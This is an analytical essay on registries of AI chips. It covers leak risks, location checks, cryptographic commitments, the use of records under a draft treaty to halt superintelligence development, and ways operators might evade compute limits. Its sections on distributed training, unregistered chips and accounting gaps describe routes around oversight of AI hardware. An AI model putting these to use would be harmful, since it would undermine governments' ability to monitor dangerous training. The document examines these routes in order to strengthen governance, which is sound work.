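Public estimates already show roughly how much computing power the largest companies own, so a leak of those totals would do little harm. Their plans are more sensitive. A rival who saw an entry for 60,000 new chips on their way to one building, with an AI developer as the end user, could work out where the next large training run might happen and roughly when.

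Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator collecting reports on large-scale computing would be an unusually attractive target for spies. An official who left to join a competitor could also take valuable knowledge along. A chip registry that named end users would carry much the same risk.

Thieves would want the "in storage" entries, which would lead them to warehouses full of servers. At about $34,000 a chip, an eight-chip server is worth roughly $270,000. A hostile state can find the biggest data centres from satellite images, but a stolen list would also show it the smaller ones and their tenants. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that an attacker might exploit a flaw in the tracking to locate chips in military, government and critical-infrastructure systems.

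For small owners, delay may matter more than the cost of the paperwork. Richard Rudometkin, the reseller's sales executive, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements under the Commerce Department's November rule. He supports extra safeguards but fears "vilifying an entire region". A registry would not require licences, as that rule does, but it could cause similar delays if sellers had to wait for confirmation before shipping. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing. They point out that the US government already tracks some large transactions, such as cash payments to businesses of more than $10,000.

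The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also expects that worries about security, privacy and performance could push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The bill's supporters expect location checks to have the opposite effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that without them the United States must either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and that blocked customers are the most likely to turn to China. With checks, the United States could sell more freely to countries it trusts.

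Few buyers currently have another supplier, since Huawei's output is small and seems to stay in China. That could change within a few years. The supporters' argument also depends on Washington relaxing its export limits in return for the checks, but the bill does not require Washington to do so.

### Software on the chip

A registry's records can leak, while a flaw in software on the chip could let an attacker into the machine itself. Debate over the Chip Security Act often confuses these two risks because the bill provides for both a record and a security mechanism. The mechanism need not be software, since the bill also accepts the on-site audits that Rehman criticised. A registry could therefore use factory records, owners' reports and site visits, without adding anything to a chip.

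The think tank R Street Institute objects to ping checks. Its paper *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) identifies two new targets they would give attackers. One is the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the chip that protects customers' data even from the cloud company and uses its keys to prove the chip's identity. R Street argues that connecting it to a network would defeat its purpose. The other target is the 39 to 500 landmark servers. Attackers could flood them with traffic or tamper with the delays, and each server would have a network path to the chips it tracks.

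The severity of the first problem depends on the design. In ordinary attestation, the host computer can pass the challenge to the sealed-off area and send back the signed reply, so that area needs no network connection of its own. A ping check could work the same way, though the extra delay would make the location estimate less precise. Flooding the landmarks would mostly cause false alarms. A hacked landmark would be worse, because it could hold the network addresses of thousands of chips.

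The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that a location mechanism could become a way to disable chips, perhaps in hospitals or power systems, and that any flaws would remain in old chips for years. It compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The next year, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw that let users encrypt their messages and keep the government out. The Center incorrectly describes this flaw as a way in for outsiders. The example is still a useful warning for a registry, because honest owners would bear the burden of a check that cheats could avoid.

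TechNet, a technology industry group, adds that many secure data centres have no outside connection at all, so they could not answer a ping.

The supporters have a good answer to that, since the bill accepts audits at such sites. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that a ping check could use the attestation already built into chips, needs no new hardware and cannot reveal what a chip computes. It notes that operators already monitor each GPU's power use, which could reveal a company's training schedule. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* likewise says that a timing check can confirm a location without sending any other data.

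The Action Fund overstates two of its replies. It says the bill forbids kill switches, when the bill merely does not require them. It also says location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of smuggling or tampering. That may be true of the ping results, but it is not true of the separate record that Commerce could keep. The reply therefore answers the objection to software much better than the objection to a list.

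### Ways to limit access

The simplest protection is to store less detail where many people can see it. Supporters say a ping check can locate a chip to within around 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the figure at 60 miles and considers that enough to identify the country almost every time. A registry's everyday database could give only a region, with exact addresses stored elsewhere. But if a region contains only one data centre, naming the region reveals the address. The keeper should merge regions until each contains several chip owners.

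Splitting a registry across separate databases makes stealing any one of them less useful. One could link serial numbers to code numbers for owners, a second could link the codes to names, and a third could link them to addresses. Gun records in the United States are even more scattered, because federal law bars a central register of gun owners. When police recover a gun, federal agents ask the maker which wholesaler received it, then ask the wholesaler and finally the dealer. A routine trace takes about a week, which would be fast enough for one smuggled server but far too slow for finding a million chips in an emergency.

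The registry should also log every search with the official's name and reason, and an auditor outside the agency should read the log. A daily limit on how many addresses each official can view would give the auditor time to notice misuse. At 50 addresses a day, a dishonest official would need 200 days to copy 10,000.

Sastry and colleagues hope new technology will let regulators check compliance while learning as little as a yes or no. But an official who could ask whether a company had more than a given number of chips could find any total up to 131,000 with 17 well-chosen questions, so the registry must also limit the number of questions.

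A standby registry could go further and keep the exact records sealed until a legal trigger, such as a vote in Congress or a court order. The keeper could encrypt them and split the key among five trustees, any three of whom could together open the files. But governments change such rules in emergencies. In 1942, Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Trustees who could refuse to open the files would offer some protection, though they might also refuse when the need was real.

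### Committing to a record without showing it

Owners can also keep the records themselves and file only a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a record's contents without revealing them. The method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. In practice, nobody can recover an unpredictable text from its string or find two texts that produce the same string.

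Suppose Harbour Compute, the invented cloud company, has 6,000 chips in Malaysia.

1. The company writes the record *m*, with the address, the serial numbers and the main customer.
2. It picks a long random number *r*.
3. It calculates *h* = *H*(*r*, *m*), signs *h* and files it with the registry. It keeps *r* and *m* secret.
4. When the law requires disclosure, it hands over *r* and *m*.
5. The registry calculates *H*(*r*, *m*) again and compares the result with *h*.

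The random number prevents a spy from guessing what a record contains and checking the guess against its hash. If a record contained only a site and a number of chips, a spy could try every number up to 100,000 for each of 500 known data centres. An ordinary computer could hash those 50 million combinations in a minute or so. Adding a 256-bit random number creates far too many combinations to try.

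If the two hashes match, Harbour Compute has not changed the record since filing it. The hashes would still match if the record was false or incomplete when the company filed it. For example, 2,000 of the 6,000 chips could already have been in China, or the company could have left out a second hall. Inspectors would have to check that the record was both accurate and complete.

A company could also file several commitments with different contents and later open whichever suited it, so the registry should accept only one from each owner per period. Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggest in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that each signed commitment also include a hash of the previous one, which binds the owner to its whole history. They would combine several hash functions, since these can weaken with age, so that the commitment stays secure as long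 as one of them does.

Commitments have a serious drawback for a standby registry, which can't open them without the owner's cooperation. Owners would have the most reason to refuse just when officials needed the records. Officials would at least know who had refused, and could inspect those companies first. Giving trustees a sealed copy of the records would solve the problem, but the copy could be stolen. Commitments therefore suit governments that will not hand over a list at all better than they suit companies that a law can compel to provide one.

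### Military and intelligence clusters

Governments are unlikely to give a commercial registry the addresses of their military and intelligence clusters. If the law exempts these chips from registration, they will look missing when officials compare shipments with registered chips. If agencies held 50,000 of them, officials would either waste time looking for them or get used to a gap of that size, and smuggled chips could then go unnoticed.

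A better arrangement is for an office with security clearance to sign for each chip by serial number, while the registry marks the chip "government custody" and leaves its site blank. This still reveals the total number of chips in government custody, which may itself be secret. The total can also be worked out by subtraction when a cloud company runs classified data centres for an agency. If the company had bought a million chips and listed 950,000, anyone who knew both figures could guess where the other 50,000 were. The cleared office would then have to do the subtraction itself and tell the registry only whether the numbers matched. An inspector general or a legislative committee could check the office's work.

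Foreign governments would have little reason to believe the result. If countries ever agreed to limit AI training, secret clusters could be the largest exception to the limit.

### What rival states could exchange

Arms-control negotiators have long faced the same problem. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) observes that most states are reluctant to declare what they have, and proposes commitments as an early step. A later paper by Philippe, Glaser and Felten applies the idea to North Korea. The United States wants North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites, but North Korea does not want to hand over a list of targets.

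The proposed solution is a Merkle tree, which joins many commitments under one hash. Each site's commitment is a leaf. The state hashes the leaves in pairs, then pairs and hashes the results until a single hash remains, and publishes only that hash. To open a site later, it reveals that site's record and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the published hash, and the other sites stay hidden. Each record can also have layers, so a state could reveal now that a site exists and wait until shortly before an inspection to reveal what it contains.

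Philippe and colleagues give every point on a map its own leaf, including the empty ones. On a grid with points about a mile apart, North Korea needs 151,200 leaves. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens that leaf. A listed site can wait for its normal inspection, but an unlisted one gets a special inspection straight away. The same grid would need about five million leaves for the contiguous United States, which a computer can easily handle. The states would have to limit these challenges, or one could map the other's data centres by asking about every point.

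For chips, the United States and China could start by exchanging national totals for each model, along with the top hash of a tree of data centres. Each could then open some sites to the other every year. If a country had 200 sites, 10 of them with false records, 20 sites opened at random would include at least one of those 10 about two times in three. The choice has to be random, because a government that picked the sites would start with those everyone already knew about. Opening a site reveals it permanently, so at 20 new sites a year the other side would know all 200 within ten years.

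Inspectors could check a declaration without seeing the full record. Nuclear researchers have developed information barriers, devices that measure a warhead and show only whether it passes the test. A similar device could collect signed replies from every chip in a data hall and show only whether the count matched the declaration. Both governments would have to trust the device.

A complete Chinese declaration would include the serial numbers of smuggled chips, which American prosecutors could use to trace the sellers. So China would probably leave those chips out unless the two governments first agreed on an amnesty.

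## What authorities could do with the records later

Authorities could use the records in six ways. The mildest is tracing smuggled chips, and the strictest is a shutdown that two countries could each check in the other. An amnesty would give up the tracing in return for help with the shutdown.

| Use | What the registry supplies | What else it takes | Time saved, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing diverted chips | Each chip's last confirmed holder | Investigators, and cooperation abroad | Weeks or months per case |
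| Finding every holder above a size | Totals by owner and building | A search for unlisted chips | Six months |
| Reports or licences for large training runs | A list of who could carry one out | A law, and checks on what chips compute | Weeks |
| Freezing transfers | A dated list to compare with later counts | Power over sales at home and abroad | Six months |
| Moving chips into monitored data centres | Numbers and addresses | Space, electricity, money and inspectors | Weeks or months of searching, none of the building work |
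| Ordering machines switched off | Addresses and operators | Emergency powers, and people on site or switches on the chips | Days for large sites, months for small ones |

The time savings are rough estimates, because no government is known to have done any of this with a chip registry. The six months in two of the rows is the time assumed earlier for owners to enter the chips they already have. Both rows count the same saving, since officials can use one list for either purpose.

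### Tracing diverted chips

Suppose police in Singapore open a crate of servers that should be in Malaysia. With a registry, they could look up a chip's serial number and see who last held the chip, who sold it and when it last sent a signed reply. Otherwise, they would have to ask each company in the supply chain in turn, as in an American gun trace. That could easily take months for a chip that has crossed three borders, and the reseller may have closed. If many chips go missing at once, like the roughly 50,000 that Nvidia had not catalogued at Megaspeed, a registry would at least give investigators a list to start from.

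Although a trace does not bring the chip back, governments could act on the findings. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe refusing licences to exporters whose reports look suspicious, investigating their customers and agreeing on joint trade restrictions. Customs officers could also seize unregistered chips, and chipmakers could deny them software updates. The United States can already refuse export licences, investigate and seize smuggled goods, so tracing could probably begin sooner than other uses of the records.

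### Finding every large holder

A government that wants to limit the largest training runs needs to know everyone who has enough chips for one. Officials could use a registry to identify most of these holders by adding up the chips for each ultimate owner and each building. The most detailed plan for the steps after that is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would remain in force until developers could build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

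Barnett, who works at the same institute, builds on this draft. In Barnett's plan, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and gather every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would check what the chips there were doing, and track new chips from the factory so that only monitored data centres received them. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to get round. Each government would do this at home and let the others verify it. People could keep using existing models. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development would require much the same equipment and records as stopping it, though a government that relied mainly on legal liability would need them less.

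The draft treaty specifies a cluster size and deadlines, which Barnett's outline does not. It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the upper limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit.

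The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that threshold. Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would give each cluster's location, chip types and quantities, serial numbers where available, and connections between chips. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

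An appendix has a different timetable for registering clusters, which depends on their size.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Registered by | Time the cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run, except for the largest clusters, since 100,000 H100s could finish one in under three hours. The appendix gives the smallest clusters far longer than the 120 days in the treaty's main text. The longer period looks more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

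The first two deadlines assume that governments have prepared. On day 1, they should already be monitoring the locations of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, which a standby registry would record. Without a registry, intelligence agencies could probably still find the largest data centres within days or weeks. The registry would therefore save the most time on clusters of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which are large enough to matter but which agencies could miss because of their size.

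### Reports and licences for training runs

A milder law could let large training runs continue but require developers to report them or get a licence. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari points out that such rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

Officials can use a registry to work out the most computing each developer could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator shows that its chips had no time left for a secret run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. On the draft treaty's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month's chip-hours to rule one out. An operator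 could still evade this check by spreading a run across smaller gaps over several months.

The registry supplies only the 7.2 million. To account for the rest, inspectors would need the operator's logs and a way to test them, such as repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Officials could also use the list of large holders to see whom to send the forms to, but that would save little time compared with the year or so it takes to write the rules.

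### Freezing transfers

In a freeze, nobody may sell, lease or move a covered chip without permission. Under the draft treaty, an international technical body would have to approve every transfer, and inspectors could watch it.

Officials can announce a freeze in a day, but to check whether owners comply, they need a list of where the chips were when it began. If making that list takes six months, an owner can move 5,000 chips in that time and then declare them at the new address. With a registry, officials could compare each declaration with a record from before the announcement.

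The government would also need the legal power to enforce the freeze. American export controls can stop a sale to Malaysia, but they generally do not cover a sale from one California company to another, so a domestic freeze would probably need a new law or an emergency order. Officials would have to decide quickly how to handle repairs and chips on their way to buyers. A freeze would also leave many newly sold chips in warehouses, where electronic checks cannot reach them.

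### Moving chips into monitored data centres

The draft treaty would let most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, once inspectors had installed cameras and other equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely for permitted work, much as cloud customers do now.

Planners could use the registry to work out how many chips would arrive in each region. Every 100,000 H100s would need room for 12,500 eight-chip servers and about 130 megawatts of power. Scher and colleagues expect that some governments would have to build extra capacity, and better records would not shorten construction. US officials would also need money to compensate owners, as the Constitution requires when the government takes private property. Officials could use each chip's registry entry to check that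 it had arrived.

For new chips, the treaty goes further than a registry would. If inspectors could not track a factory's production, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Members would normally refuse to sell to countries outside the treaty, and the United States and China could together cap the number of chips made each year.

### Switching machines off

If inspectors cannot tell whether a data centre's chips are being used for something forbidden, the draft treaty requires the operator to power them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end useful services.

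With a registry, officials would know which chip owners to contact. Orders to the five largest owners would cover more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, although some of their data centres are outside the United States. Those companies could shut down a large site within hours of a valid order. Officials would spend most of their effort on the thousands of smaller owners, whom they would first have to find if there were no registry.

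Switches on the chips could eventually help enforce a shutdown. Ansari describes a design in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expires. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that a software version could be ready within a year, but that a well-equipped owner could tamper with it. Ansari cites estimates that a stronger hardware version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, a shutdown would depend on operators obeying and on inspectors being able to visit those who may not.

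### What ownership records leave out

A registry can correctly list the owner, operator and tenant of every chip in a data hall without recording whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. In those tests nobody was trying to hide anything, and no one has systematically tested the method against an operator who was.

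Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Training has normally needed much faster connections than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The chips could still be used to run finished models but could not be combined efficiently for a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt this will work for long, because researchers are rapidly finding ways to train over slower connections.

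Customers who rent chips remotely might also be missing from the registry if they split an order among several cloud companies. A cloud company can already cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but it cannot see what that customer rents elsewhere. A customer it turns away can also try a company in another country.

The registry also does not show where a trained model has gone. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that anyone with access can copy. Barnett puts the largest openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the weights over different machines and save earlier versions. Barnett therefore considers verified deletion an unsolved problem. Even if a government switched off every chip that had trained a dangerous model, it could not show that no copy remained.

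### Why running a model takes so few chips

To train a model, chips adjust its weights over and over while they process trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To run the model, they only apply the finished weights. The usual approximations are

training = 6 × *N* × *D*

running = 2 × *N* × *A*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in training and *A* the number of tokens the model processes or writes in use. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Meta could have generated roughly 47 billion such answers with the computing it used for training.

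The minimum number of chips needed to run a model depends mostly on memory, since the chips have to hold all the weights at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs 13 of them. The draft treaty allows up to 16 outside monitored facilities, so anyone with two eight-chip servers could legally run some of the best open models unobserved. Scher and colleagues accept this for existing models. A company with millions of users still needs a very large cluster, so widespread use is easier to detect than private use.

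Barnett concludes that governments have to stop a dangerous model before anyone finishes training it. Afterwards, they would need to watch every cluster of a dozen chips, and a registry of large holders would be little help. A model that could do AI research would make the problem worse, because its owner could use it to find more efficient training methods. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement may already be out of date, and Barnett writes that AI companies are racing to automate their research. Thirteen chips can run only a limited number of copies of a model at once, though, so a large automated research effort would still need a large cluster.

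### Training spread over many sites

Developers may also be able to train a model without a large cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who splits a run among many small sites, each with no more computing power than the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and connects them by ordinary internet lines. The method works like this:

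1. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
3. It sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed.
4. The sites average these changes, update their copies and start again.

The sites exchange far less data than chips in a normal cluster do, but some of their work goes to waste. Rahman's model of the loss amounts to

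*Q* = *C* × *η* × *χ*

where *C* is the number of calculations the chips perform and *Q* is the number that one efficient data centre would need to produce an equally good model. The factor *η* (eta) covers losses from working apart, mainly because the copies drift in different directions between exchanges. The factor *χ* (chi) covers a different loss. A small site has too little memory for a large model, and a small model gains less and less from further training.

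Rahman assumes the developer has two years and looks for the cheapest hardware that could pass various limits. The target is the number of calculations left after the *η* loss but before the *χ* loss.

| Target in FLOP | Small sites | Hardware cost | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the draft treaty's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, the EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, the size of Llama 3.1 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
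| 10²⁶, a California threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The result in the first row depends little on the new method, since on the treaty's own figures a single group of 16 H100s would reach the banned level in two years. Between the second row and the last, the cost rises more than a hundredfold while *Q* roughly triples. The method is therefore a serious threat to a low limit but a much weaker threat to a high one.

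These results come from a simulation, and nobody has publicly trained a model this way at close to the larger sizes. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft treaty's threshold for a ban and a two-hundredth of the figure in the last row. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with 16 copies or fewer and extrapolated them to thousands. The two-year run also depends on a treaty having slowed progress. Rahman calculates that at today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods.

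Rahman rates a chip registry combined with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups, and moderately effective against governments. Monitoring internet traffic is rated lowest. Splitting a training run across sites makes a registry more useful in one respect. There are more chips to hide, because at home internet speeds the run needs hardware costing about three times as much as in a single data centre. It would also warn officials if many registered chips stopped responding to location checks.

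The draft treaty counts chips networked to work together as one cluster, so the developer would legally have to register all these sites. But an inspector who found a site in the first or last row would see only 16 H100s, which need no registration on their own. A registry that lists individual chips would be harder to evade by splitting them across sites. If one company owned 34 groups of 16 chips, its total would be 544 wherever it put them, provided the registry linked the company to its subsidiaries.

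Older, unregistered chips weaken this defence because, according to research Rahman cites, different kinds of chip can work together in one training run. A developer could declare its new chips honestly and add older ones to exceed a limit without the regulator noticing. This risk would be greatest if the registry began with new sales, and a thorough opening inventory would reduce it by leaving fewer unregistered chips. Location checks would not solve the problem, since many older chips lack the necessary software and cannot receive it.

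Rahman also recommends limiting how much memory an unregistered cluster may have, which would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. The draft treaty's definition already includes such a limit. The cheapest hardware for the 10²⁵ row exceeds it, so each of those 34 sites would have to register even on its own. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a run that size by about half, to perhaps $46 million. Rahman also recommends paying whistleblowers, since a split run needs many people to install and maintain the machines.

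### How falling needs shorten a registry's life

On the estimates Barnett cites, better methods cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model between threefold and sixtyfold a year. If a run needs *N*₀ chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of the same length needs

*N* = *N*₀ / *g*^*t*

A run that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,100 (10,000 / 9) after two years of threefold annual progress. With sixtyfold annual progress, it would need about three (10,000 / 3,600).

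A registry could still list those three chips, but so many people would own three that the entry would be almost useless to officials. A registry that covers only clusters above a certain size will no longer reliably catch today's 10,000-chip run once someone could repeat it on a cluster below that size. The table shows how long that would take. The slowest rate, 1.5-fold, is Rahman's assumption for progress under a treaty that restricts research.

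| Smallest cluster covered | 1.5-fold a year | Threefold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 chips | 11 years | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 16 chips | 16 years | 5.9 years | 19 months |

At the sixtyfold rate, a registry of clusters would take longer to build than it would stay useful, based on the 37-month estimate given earlier. But that rate can hardly last, because after four years the same run would need less than a thousandth of one chip. At the threefold rate, a registry with a low threshold would be useful for several years, but only if someone kept it up to date, since neglected records lose most of their coverage within 18 months.

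Barnett and the draft treaty would restrict AI research as well as hardware because of the difference between the first two columns. Restricting research is probably the hardest part of the plan to accept and to enforce. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but think this one is necessary. A chip registry contains no information about research, so governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

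The falling chip counts apply to repeating today's run, but developers have mostly used better methods to train better models, not cheaper ones. According to figures Rahman cites, spending on leading training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing as the year before, so the largest runs grow nearly fivefold each year. If these trends continued for two years, repeating today's results would take about 1,100 chips, but matching the leaders would take about 230,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster large enough to be easy to notice even without a registry.

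How long a registry stays useful depends on what governments fear. If they want to control who first builds a system more capable than any before it, the largest clusters may remain the ones to watch for many years. If they fear a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the number of chips needed to produce that ability falls every year. If it falls threefold each year, then about two years after a 10,000-chip run first produces the ability, a cluster too small for a registry with a 1,000-chip threshold could produce it too.
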